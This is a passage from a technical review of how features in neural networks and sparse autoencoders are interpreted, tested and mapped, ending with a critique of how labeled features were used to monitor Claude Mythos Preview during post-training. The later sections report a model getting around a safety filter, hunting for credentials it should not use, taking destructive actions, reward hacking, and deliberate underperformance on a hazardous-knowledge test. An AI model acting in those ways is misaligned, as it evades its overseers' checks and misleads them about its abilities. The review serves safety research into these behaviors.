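Across several hundred units in nine networks, the program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. The researchers estimate that noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. They then used the program to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted. This shows that a unit can be easy to predict just because its strong examples look alike and differ from its weak ones, but it doesn't prove that people solve the task by comparing appearances.

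Even an untrained network can have such units. The program scored above chance on a classifier with its initial random weights, whose units appeared to respond mainly to color. A correct prediction, like the descriptions of random networks in Heap and colleagues' experiment, may therefore reflect a simple regularity in the images rather than a concept the network learned.

### Larger models and less extreme images

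In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether units are easier to predict in larger networks, which have more room for separate concepts. They used nine image models with 7 million to 89 million parameters. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

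People were correct about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were natural photographs. No model was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs. In the 2024 program's wider comparison of 835 models, those that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were harder to predict (the correlation between accuracy and predictability was about −0.5).

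The most important result for neighborhood explanations is that accuracy fell when the new photographs were less extreme than the examples. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same extreme examples but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, with less extreme weak images to match. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. With synthetic images, it fell almost to chance. The units people found easy at the extremes were not reliably the ones they found easy in the harder versions.

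One could object that the harder task is unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to another at lower ones. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This is weak evidence against the objection, because two concepts with overlapping ranges can also produce a smooth curve. But if the objection is right, top-activating examples would leave out the unit's second meaning, which counts against them too.

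The human evidence supports prediction only at the top of a unit's range. This agrees with the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues that extreme inputs do not determine the middle of the range. But the theorem covers only the worst case, while the experiment tested randomly chosen units from ordinary trained networks.

These experiments used single channels of image models, so their results may not carry over to other directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) simulated the task with a program in place of people, using directions found by clustering an image model's activations. The program predicted these directions better than it predicted individual neurons at every level of difficulty, though its accuracy fell for both as the new images became less extreme. The program is only a rough substitute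 for people, because its choices matched theirs well only in early layers.

### Reviewing SAE features in pairs

SAE features for language models raise a further problem, because people usually see a written label alongside the examples. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers used a new visual tool to review features from an SAE with 16,384 entries, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the tool had explanations by three language models and 20 examples, five from each quarter of the feature's activation range.

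The tool first showed reviewers pairs of neighboring features, those whose decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.40, with their examples side by side. The reviewers judged whether each pair divided a concept sensibly. One reviewer found that feature 13143 fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while its neighbor, feature 13256, fired only on "state". The first feature apparently covered every word with that prefix except "state". This resembles the absorption of "algebra" described earlier.

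Each feature looked fine by itself, and the written explanations were accurate. The gap in the first feature became visible only in comparison with the second. The near neighbor showed where to look for an exception, although it didn't explain what feature 13143 meant, which is what neighbors are usually used for. The reviewer still needed both sets of examples to recognize the exception, since cosine similarity alone can't distinguish an arbitrary split from a reasonable one.

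In the later stages, the reviewers judged single features and explained what was wrong with the bad ones. They were much better than automated scores at spotting features whose examples had no common pattern. A rule based only on the scores found 10% of these features and classified 58% of them as well explained, while the reviewers found between 67% and 87%, depending on the session. Kim and colleagues checked these results against labels for 233 features. One of them assigned the labels with the help of a language model's reasoning, so the labels are careful judgments but not independent ground truth.

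With only three reviewers, the study can show that a type of failure exists but not how common it is. Each reviewer spent about two hours and assigned between 138 and 168 labels by hand. The tool showed them ambiguous cases by design, so the share of failures they found doesn't apply to features in general. A classifier then extended their judgments to the rest of the dictionary, but not reliably. The labels assigned by hand had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.65, averaged over the categories, while the extended ones scored between 0.23 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed the same features one at a time, so it can't show how many more failures people find by looking at pairs.

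### When the label comes first

The study also gives a small example of anchoring, the tendency for the first information people see to shape their later judgment. The tool grouped similar phrases from the language models' three explanations to show reviewers where the explanations overlapped. Two reviewers formed their own idea from the examples before reading these phrases, while the third read the phrases first.

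For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". The third reviewer searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate. Looking more closely in the next stage, the reviewer noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The reviewer reversed two more decisions in the same way, and Kim and colleagues attribute all three to anchoring.

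In these cases, the label made the reviewer reject a correct explanation, apparently because they had read it too literally. The more common worry is that people will accept a plausible label too easily. But three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and the reading order wasn't randomized, so the reviewer's general habits could also explain the reversals.

Suggested labels don't always mislead reviewers either. Another reviewer, who couldn't find a concept in the examples for feature 582, checked one of the suggested phrases, "careful examination of records", against them and rejected it.

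Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the examples before the suggested labels. This takes little effort and makes sense even if the effect turns out to be small. One reviewer asked for a box where they could type new text and see whether the feature fires. This would be even more useful, because reviewers could make a prediction and find out at once if it was wrong.

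## Tests of concept graphs and maps

Kim and colleagues' reviewers could check a pair of neighboring features by reading both sets of examples. A concept graph contains thousands of such pairs, too many to check this way, so its reliability depends on the rule used to link features.

### Three rules for drawing a link

The simplest rule links two features when the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is above a threshold, such as the 0.40 in Kim and colleagues' tool. This requires no text, but Bal found that a decoder vector doesn't determine when its feature fires, so two linked features may never be active together.

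A second rule links features that activate together. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) apply it to a textbook in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds a threshold chosen for that feature, and as present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any of its sentences. They compute the Jaccard similarity of every pair of features and keep each feature's strongest links. The results depend on whether presence is measured by sentence, paragraph or chapter, because two features that never appear in the same sentence can still appear together in every chapter.

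The third rule, conditional probability, gives links a direction. If a "tennis" feature fires whenever a "tennis racket" feature does, but not the other way round, "tennis" is more general and becomes the parent. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, build such graphs for images in four steps:

1. Discard features that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images.
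2. Link parent to child if the parent is active for at least 90% of the child's total activation.
3. Remove top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and any feature whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary.
4. Remove shortcuts. If A leads to B and B leads to C, drop the direct link from A to C.

The second step weights each image by how strongly the child fires. Suppose the child, "tennis racket", fires on three images with strengths 5, 4.5 and 0.5, and the parent, "tennis", is active on the first two. The weighted value is 9.5/10, or 0.95, so the link passes even though the parent is inactive on the third image.

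A parent feature can fire every time its child does and still be unrelated to it in meaning. A feature that fires on 95% of all inputs will pass a 90% threshold for conditional probability with almost any unrelated child. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious failure, in which the rule gave three children to a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning". Two were narrower time features, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time feature was weakly active.

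Their remedy is a second condition. They train a linear classifier to recognize the child's concept, take its weight vector d* as the concept's direction, and compute

score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

The score is high only if both decoder vectors point toward the child's concept. It was high for the two time features and much lower for the political one. Combining geometry with activation this way removes some links that activation alone would allow.

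### The same features in different groups

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* directly compares three ways of grouping features. The researchers took 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small and ran about 79,000 tokens of artificial text through the model, including code, web addresses, emails and five human languages. For each feature, they drew a small graph of the tokens that occur together near its strong activations. They then sorted the features into ten groups by the similarity of these graphs, by decoder cosine, or by how often each token appeared.

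Each feature was labeled "symbol" or "letter", depending on which made up most of its tokens. The groups were then scored by purity, the share of features whose label matches the majority label in their group.

| Grouped by | Overall purity | Purity of groups dominated by letters |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 76.0% | 51.6% |
| Decoder cosine | 75.4% | no such group |
| Token counts | 85.4% | 74.9% |

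Decoder cosine scored 75.4%, but symbols dominated every group, so putting all 2,048 features in a single group would have scored about the same. The token graphs scored only slightly higher overall, though they produced one group dominated by letters, which disappeared when the researchers removed the links between tokens.

The simplest method, token counts, did best. The test favors it because the labels come from the same tokens that it counts, and decoder cosine may have grouped the features by something the labels don't measure. But the groups from token graphs and from decoder cosine agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.002 on an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. Anyone who presents one of these groupings as the organization of the model's concepts should therefore say which rule produced it and check whether counting tokens does as well.

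### How splitting and absorption change the links

A graph also depends on which features the dictionary contains. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, as with the "San Francisco" features in Claude 3 Sonnet. In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire where a narrower one does, as with "math" and "algebra" earlier. For example, a "tennis" feature might fire on courts and players but not on images that activate "tennis racket".

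*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a small example of both. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Every cat has the vector pet + cat, and every dog has pet + dog. With one feature, the dictionary learns a blend that fires on both animals. With two, it learns (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2, and no feature fires on both. With three, it can learn the original directions, so a general feature, "pet", again fires on both.

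The links in this example depend on the size of the dictionary as well as on the rule:

| Features in dictionary | Links by decoder cosine | Links by joint activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | cat and dog (cosine 0.5) | none |
| 3 | none (all cosines are 0) | pet and cat, pet and dog |

The animals' vectors are the same in both rows, but only decoder cosine shows a relation when there are two features, and only joint activation shows one when there are three.

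Absorption can remove a correct link in the same way. Suppose 1,000 images show tennis and 400 of them include a racket. If the "tennis" feature fires on all 1,000, the conditional probability of "tennis" given "tennis racket" is 1, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.4. If absorption stops "tennis" from firing on 350 of the racket images, the conditional probability drops to 50/400, or 0.125, and the Jaccard similarity to 0.05. The graph loses the link, and a reader could conclude that the model treats rackets as unrelated to tennis. If a broad feature for handheld objects still fires on 90% of the racket images, the graph will show it as the only parent.

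Training for sparsity encourages solutions like these. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when a related kind of absorption pays off, in which the children disappear into a feature for the whole family, such as fruit. Let each active feature cost λ, and let an input contain k children of one family, each with a specific part of size α. The family feature alone costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². Separate features for all the children cost kλ and leave no error. The family feature is therefore cheaper when

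λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two children with α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.5. Zhang tested the prediction on families of words in SAEs for Pythia-160M. In families set aside for testing, the gap between parent and child decoder vectors followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. So a concept that the model represents clearly can still be missing from a graph because of the penalty for using an extra feature.

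The usual test for absorption works only if researchers know the general concept in advance. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this test, which uses the first letter of words. For example, researchers train a linear classifier to recognize words that start with S, then look for words where the classifier is right but the main S feature doesn't fire. If another feature fires there and points in the classifier's direction, it has probably absorbed the word.

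### Testing whole hierarchies

Grandien and colleagues went beyond single links and asked what a good hierarchy requires. They set out seven requirements and a score for each:

| Requirement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are to one another |
| Abstractness | How often a child's images are more alike than its parent's |
| Sibling similarity | The average cosine between the typical images of a parent's children |
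| Implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Dominance | When both are active, how often the parent is at least as strong |
| Refinement | When the parent is active, how often at least one child is |
| Correlation | Whether the parent gets stronger as its strongest child does |

The last four concern behavior on individual images. An image of a tennis racket should also activate "tennis", in most cases at least as strongly as "tennis racket". As a check, the researchers applied the abstractness score to the human-made hierarchy of ImageNet categories, and 94% of the links passed.

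They then compared six types of SAE on three image encoders, with about 6,144 features each. Besides the ordinary TopK SAE, there were two Matryoshka designs, one that nests dictionaries of different sizes and one that nests different numbers of active features. EWG-SAE divides its features into fixed groups, MP-SAE explains an image step by step, and H-SAE has a two-level hierarchy built in. These are the graphs for the encoder CLIP:

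| SAE | Features in graph | Links | Features below second level | Average Jaccard between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 0.02 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 0.32 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 0.00 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The ordinary TopK SAE scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so its features can form a sensible hierarchy even though it wasn't trained to produce one. It scored low on dominance, refinement and correlation. Its implication score is not very informative, because the 90% threshold admits only links that score well on implication. EWG-SAE was no better, and the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries scored near chance on abstractness.

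The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity was the only one with many levels, and its parents and children were active together far more often. Some of that depth may come from near-duplicates, since about 1,700 of its features had a sibling with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5.

H-SAE shows why a neat tree isn't evidence of a hierarchy of meaning. Its design guarantees that children appear with their parents, but its abstractness score was close to zero. Parents were nearly always more specific than their children, because the children's images had so little in common.

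For MP-SAE, linking features by conditional probability produced no graph. Linking them by the cosine between their activations, as Bricken and colleagues had done, produced a graph of 504 features, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of cases.

They also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which a parent stays active but gets weaker as its child gets stronger. For example, "tennis" might have a strength of 5 when "tennis racket" is at 2, but a strength of 1 when "tennis racket" is at 8. The link survives because the two are always active together, but the strength of "tennis" would mislead someone using it to judge how much tennis an image contains. Every type of SAE with a graph had a substantial number of parents whose activation fell as their children's rose.

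The best hierarchies contain both sensible links and odd ones. One placed many birds under a common parent and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels, probably because they have wings. Another placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". CLIP learned from captioned images, so a shared word can bring together things that look nothing alike.

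Scores based on CLIP can't detect this, because they measure similarity with CLIP itself. If CLIP places billiards tables near swimming pools, sibling similarity goes up. Grandien and colleagues accept that their scores can't replace human judgment. They also report that the graphs had similar sizes across three training runs, but this doesn't show whether the same links appeared each time.

### Concepts spread over curves and surfaces

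Many concepts vary continuously, but a graph of separate points treats each concept as one point. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that days of the week, colors, ages and temperatures lie along smooth curves or surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved a vector from the center of the "Wednesday" tokens to the center of the "Thursday" tokens, the model's predictions changed smoothly. For these concepts, neighbors in the model's own representation space are informative, and their arrangement affects its output.

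An SAE can break up such a curve in several ways. For example, four features with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can exactly reconstruct every point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, but no two of these vectors have positive cosine similarity, so a graph based on decoder similarity has no links. A graph based on joint activation does better. Each feature fires on half the circle, and perpendicular features overlap on a quarter of it, which gives them a Jaccard similarity of 1/3. Opposite features never overlap, so the links form a ring, like the original concept.

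The researchers call this "capture", meaning that a small, fixed group of features covers the whole shape. At the other extreme, "shattering", each feature covers its own stretch. One feature might fire only on Monday and another only on Tuesday, so joint activation would reveal no links between them either. In Llama, the researchers mostly found a mixture called "dilution", with many partly redundant features. For example, on the curve for years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so the latter fired again every ten years. Viewed alone, a last-digit feature would seem to respond to a strange scatter of dates.

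To find features that belong together, they fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of active features:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, h_i accounts for how common the feature is, and J_ij measures the direct link between features i and j. A strongly negative J_ij is also informative, because the pieces of a shattered curve exclude one another.

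The researchers compared five ways of linking nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising model and conditional probability separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine and the ordinary correlation between activations failed to separate them. Nine features are too few to rank the methods in general. Using the Ising model, the researchers also found a concept they hadn't been looking for, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard regrouping features this way as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

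### What a two-dimensional map keeps

Maps made with UMAP or t-SNE add another source of error. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that these methods are not designed to preserve all distances. UMAP pulls neighbors together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter. The apparent density of clusters and the gaps between them may therefore mean little.

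A two-dimensional map can't always preserve nearest neighbors. On such a map, a point can be the nearest neighbor of at most six others. If p is the nearest neighbor of both a and b, then a and b are at least as far from each other as from p, so the angle between them at p is at least 60 degrees, and only six such angles fit around a point. A hub that is the nearest neighbor of 100 features can therefore remain so for at most six of them on the map. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that faithfully displaying which points are and aren't neighbors can require many dimensions even when the data form very clear clusters.

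The usual measure of these errors is trustworthiness. For n points with k neighbors each, it is

T = 1 − 2 / (n k (2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r(i, j) − k)

The sum is over false neighbors, which are the points j that are among i's k nearest on the map but not in the original space. The term r(i, j) is j's rank by distance from i in the original space. A separate measure, continuity, covers true neighbors that are no longer among the k nearest on the map.

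*The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, reports trustworthiness scores of 0.995 for a UMAP map of final-layer vectors, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.863 for a simple linear projection, using 50 neighbors per point (k = 50). It calls the first two scores near-perfect, but the measure is lenient. A map of 10,000 points would still score 1 − 100/19,849, or 0.995, if none of each point's 50 map neighbors were among its true 50 nearest and their average true rank were 100. Such a map puts every point in roughly the right region, so it can show broad structure, but it is useless for identifying a concept's closest neighbors.

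UMAP can distort how close points are. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP drew handwritten 1s far from 4s and 7s, although some of these digits are close together in the original data and easy to confuse. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two SAE features for music albums in Gemma-2-2b. They were each other's true nearest neighbors, but the UMAP map misrepresented how close they were. The paper's alternative method covers the features with small overlapping balls and links two balls if they share a feature. This keeps such pairs together, but the paper gives examples rather than an error rate.

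Biologists have argued about the same maps. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) concludes that the distortion makes them counterproductive for exploring cell data. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) replies that the maps can preserve neighborhoods and classes, which is often what people need, even though they don't preserve distances. The two positions are compatible if researchers use a map to suggest groups and then check those groups in the original space.

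### A graph checked against a textbook

Winnicki and colleagues tried to build a more useful graph by choosing its features first. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model, along with textbooks on world history and geology for comparison. They shortlisted up to 30,000 features that were more active in the biology text or concentrated in particular parts of it. An automated judge then decided whether each feature's concept was visible in its example sentences, belonged to biology and was more distinctive there than in the comparison text. This step removed features for punctuation and general textbook language, which would otherwise have linked unrelated topics.

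They then checked the graph against the book's chapters, assigning each feature to the chapter where it mainly occurs. The last column shows the average distance between features of the same chapter divided by the average distance between features of different chapters.

| Unit for joint activation | Link weight within one chapter | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
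| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

This is a better test than judging whether the picture looks sensible, and it shows that links based on sentences or paragraphs follow the book's topics much more closely than links based on whole chapters. But some of the agreement comes from the method itself, because features that share a sentence also share a chapter, and the shortlist favored features concentrated in a few places. A graph of ordinary words might match the topics just as well, since "lung" and "trachea" also tend to appear in the same chapter. Without that comparison, or one with a random network, we can't tell from the scores how much of the structure comes from the model rather than the book.

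Their method for labeling links is useful for any graph. For each link, they collect sentences in which both features fire and sentences in which only one does. One link joined a feature described as "yellow" to one for national parks. The sentences in which both fired were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link came from the place name rather than the color.

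## Neighbor-based labels in safety assessments

A wrong label can do more harm in a safety assessment than in a graph of a biology textbook, because the label can affect which transcripts people read, what a company changes in training, and what the company reports about a model's motives. In April 2026, Anthropic used labeled SAE features to assess the safety of Claude Mythos Preview. It offered the model only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

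### From a feature to a flagged transcript

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used its features to monitor post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They worked as follows:

1. List concepts of concern, such as deception, unsafe behavior, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
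2. Generate contrastive pairs, which are similar texts with and without the concept, and use them to find the matching features. Add features that stood out in earlier investigations.
3. Periodically sample transcripts from training, and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
4. Flag a transcript if that maximum is in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
5. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and remove the clusters in which the feature fired for uninteresting reasons.
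6. Filter the remaining clusters for worrying behavior, and have people review the worst.

Anthropic displays the features from its example episodes beside their top-activating examples and the output tokens they promote most.

Choosing features with contrastive pairs is better than searching a list of labels for the word "deception", because the feature has to respond to a difference between texts. But the pairs determine which difference that is, so if one text in each pair merely discusses deception, the method may find a feature for the topic rather than for deceiving.

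In some of the removed clusters, the model was only reading about the concept, and in others it was writing fiction in which a character expressed it. We can't tell from a list of example passages whether a feature distinguishes these cases from real misbehavior by the model, so Claude has to make the distinction afterwards by looking at the transcript.

The 99th-percentile threshold is also less demanding than it may sound. About 1% of the calibration transcripts exceed it for any given feature, even if all of them are harmless. If a team monitored 50 independent features, a harmless transcript would exceed at least one threshold with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Long transcripts are more likely to exceed a threshold because they give each feature more chances to reach a high maximum. If successive stretches of text were independent, a harmless transcript ten times as long as those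 in the calibration set would exceed a single feature's threshold 9.6% of the time.

Most flags can therefore be false even when a feature is informative. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains a certain behavior, and that a feature flags 80% of those and 1% of the others. Among the flagged transcripts, the share with the behavior is

0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999) ≈ 7%

The flag raises the probability from 0.1% to 7%, which makes the transcript well worth reading but doesn't establish what happened in it. Anthropic presents individual episodes and doesn't give the share of flags that turned out to matter, so we can't compare these figures with the real ones.

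Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but it never used the activations directly as a training signal. This precaution is sensible with any label, because penalizing a feature could teach a model to avoid activating it without changing the behavior.

### What a "guilt and shame" feature can establish

In one flagged episode, a coding task involved deleting files, but a bug in the training scenario had left the model without the necessary tool. The model found a workaround that produced a valid solution. While it was considering the workaround, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired.

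Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for this would, by its interpretation, teach the model to ignore an implied restriction, which the model "internally represents as morally wrong", and that the model could generalize this to other situations.

The researchers measured the activation, so we know it was unusually high for that feature. The top-activating examples are evidence that the feature responds to guilt and shame, at least in the kind of text they came from. They don't show that the feature means the same thing in a coding session, or that the guilt concerns the model's own action. The interpretation also depends on the missing tool having functioned as a prohibition for the model, when it might have been only an obstacle.

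The feature would also have fired here if it responded to something broader, such as any awkward compromise or any result that departs from what someone asked for. Its strongest examples could still all be about guilt, because guilty people describe such situations most intensely. Running the same task with explicit permission to use the workaround would help test this. If the feature fired just as strongly, "moral wrongdoing" would be the wrong label for what it detects in this setting.

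Anthropic interpreted features more carefully in another episode, where the model tried to get around a safety filter that had blocked part of its plan. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but a second method, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model was treating its new plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the fact that the model was circumventing a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong." The same distinction applies to the guilt feature, but its label already includes the moral judgment.

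The flag was still useful because it led reviewers to a training scenario with a missing tool. They could see this defect in the transcript, so the finding didn't depend on the feature's label being right.

### When amplifying a feature suppresses the act

Readers may also use a feature's label to predict what will happen if someone changes the feature. Anthropic tested this on a transcript in which the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them where it shouldn't have. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. The label suggests that adding the feature's direction would make the model behave more recklessly.

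Strongly amplifying the direction suppressed the search, and the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the direction also suppressed the search, but the model went on with the task by ordinary means, without considering the risky step. These effects appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the output incoherent.

Anthropic found the same pattern with other features for transgressive actions. In some settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted act more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. The researchers suggest that such a feature makes the act more salient but also carries a negative connotation, which can trigger refusal when the feature is strong enough.

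A simple calculation shows how this could produce opposite effects. Let the probability of the act be the probability that the model considers it, times the probability that it doesn't then refuse. With invented numbers:

| Steering | Considers the act | Does not refuse | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the feature | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| None | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Add a little | 80% | 80% | 64% |
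| Add a lot | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

The label "unsafe and risky code" could be correct in every row. It describes the feature's content, which doesn't determine whether amplifying the feature increases the corresponding behavior. Ronge and colleagues found steering effects that didn't exactly match the labeled concept, but here the effect is the opposite of what the label suggests.

### Ten negative neighbors at a cosine of 0.13

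To support the dual-role explanation, Anthropic ranked a set of emotion vectors by their cosine similarity to the "unsafe and risky code" feature. The researchers had made these vectors by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who felt different emotions. The ten closest vectors all represented negative, high-arousal emotions, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", at a cosine similarity of 0.13.

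Whether 0.13 is high depends on the width of the model's representation space, which isn't public. The table shows the chance baseline for random directions at three possible widths, assuming, for illustration, 200 emotion vectors.

| Assumed width | 0.13 in standard deviations above zero | Highest cosine expected among 200 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8.3 | 0.05 |
| 8,192 | 11.8 | 0.04 |
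| 16,384 | 16.6 | 0.03 |

At any of these widths, a similarity of 0.13 is far higher than evenly spread random directions would produce. But if the feature and the emotion vectors effectively varied in only about 630 dimensions, the random baseline would also reach 0.13, and a nearest neighbor at that similarity would be ordinary regardless of the model's width.

Whatever the width, each of the top three emotions accounts for only about 1.7% of the feature's squared length. Having ten such neighbors adds little if they resemble one another. Suppose that k unit vectors all have cosine c with the feature and cosine ρ with each other. Together they account for a share of

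k c² / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

With k = 10 and c = 0.13, the emotion vectors together explain 17% of the feature if they are perpendicular to one another (ρ = 0), but only 2.1% if their pairwise cosine is 0.8. Vectors for hatred, disgust and rage probably overlap a good deal, in which case nearly all of the feature remains unexplained.

The overlap also weakens the argument from "ten out of ten", because the ten neighbors aren't independent draws. If they were, and half of all the emotion vectors were negative and aroused, all ten would be of that kind about once in 1,000 tries. But if the emotions lie roughly along a line from calm and pleasant to agitated and unpleasant, any feature that leans slightly toward either end will have ten neighbors from that end. A random direction could produce an equally coherent list, as random directions in BERT did with sentences. It would help to compare this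 feature with others, especially ones for harmless code. If many of those also have ten negative neighbors, the list doesn't explain the refusals. Anthropic doesn't report this comparison alongside the result.

The neighbors don't quite match the proposed mechanism either. Anthropic suggests that strong activation engages a "guilt/refusal circuit", but the top three emotions are forms of hostility rather than guilt. They do fit the claim about neighbors, which was only that they are negative and high-arousal.

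Another experiment in the same assessment provides better support. The researchers took coding sessions that had ended in destructive actions, cut them off just before the action, and had an earlier version of the model continue them. Steering toward frustration or paranoia made the model deliberate more and behave less destructively, while steering toward peacefulness or relaxation had the opposite effect. A direction that leans toward negative emotions might therefore make the model more cautious.

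The size of the effect is still uncertain. Adding the unsafe-code feature at strength s pushes the model by only 0.13s along "enraged", so most of the push is in other directions. Removing the emotional component from the feature's decoder vector and steering with the remainder would test the effect directly. If the model still refused, the cause would have to lie in the other 98% or so. The steering result would be valid either way, because it doesn't depend on the list of neighbors.

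### Cross-checks and their limits

Anthropic's main cross-check besides steering was an "activation verbalizer", an earlier version of the model trained to turn the activation at a single token into a short written description. This avoids collecting examples for each feature. But the verbalizer is a language model, and Anthropic warns that its descriptions may include details that aren't in the activation. The researchers treat a concept as solid evidence if it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially at several tokens.

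Consistency across descriptions rules out random errors more easily than systematic ones. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, though the model never mentioned one in its text. But the task instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, and a verbalizer that guessed from this context could repeat the same guess at many tokens. Hundreds of matching descriptions may therefore not be independent evidence.

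SAE features partly supported the explanation. A feature for self-aware rule breaking was active, but the researchers found none for awareness of graders. They trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE lacked such a feature, perhaps because it was too small to have learned one. That is plausible, since dictionaries leave out many concepts, but it meant that finding the feature would have supported the explanation while failing to find it didn't count against it. The researchers did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote in this case.

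Steering also has limits. Anthropic added directions at every token, whereas a feature is normally active at only some of them. Most of these analyses also used early versions of the model, and the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so the results may not hold for later versions.

In its experiments on awareness of being tested, Anthropic subtracted directions for this awareness and, as a control, unrelated directions such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving. Subtracting the test-related directions led to moderately more misbehavior, mostly cooperation with misuse. The unrelated directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects, so steering in general couldn't explain the whole result.

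Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, show what can happen when researchers include such a control for labeled features. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered with 15 SAE features and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

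recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The best feature recovered 25%, which gives an accuracy of about 26%. Features related to deception, test awareness or multiple-choice questions generally did best. But an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, while features for accuracy and truthfulness or for optimal performance had no significant effect. Nguyen and colleagues call the results ambiguous because steering may only have added noise that disrupted the instructed behavior. If the emoticon feature had not been tested, the results for features with relevant labels would have looked more convincing.

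### Later assessments rely less on labeled features

By June 2026, Anthropic had switched to monitoring with trained probes, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. A probe is a direction that researchers fit to distinguish examples of a concept from other examples. During most of post-training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested. A Claude-based investigator then examined suspicious transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, whose verbalizer describes activations in words.

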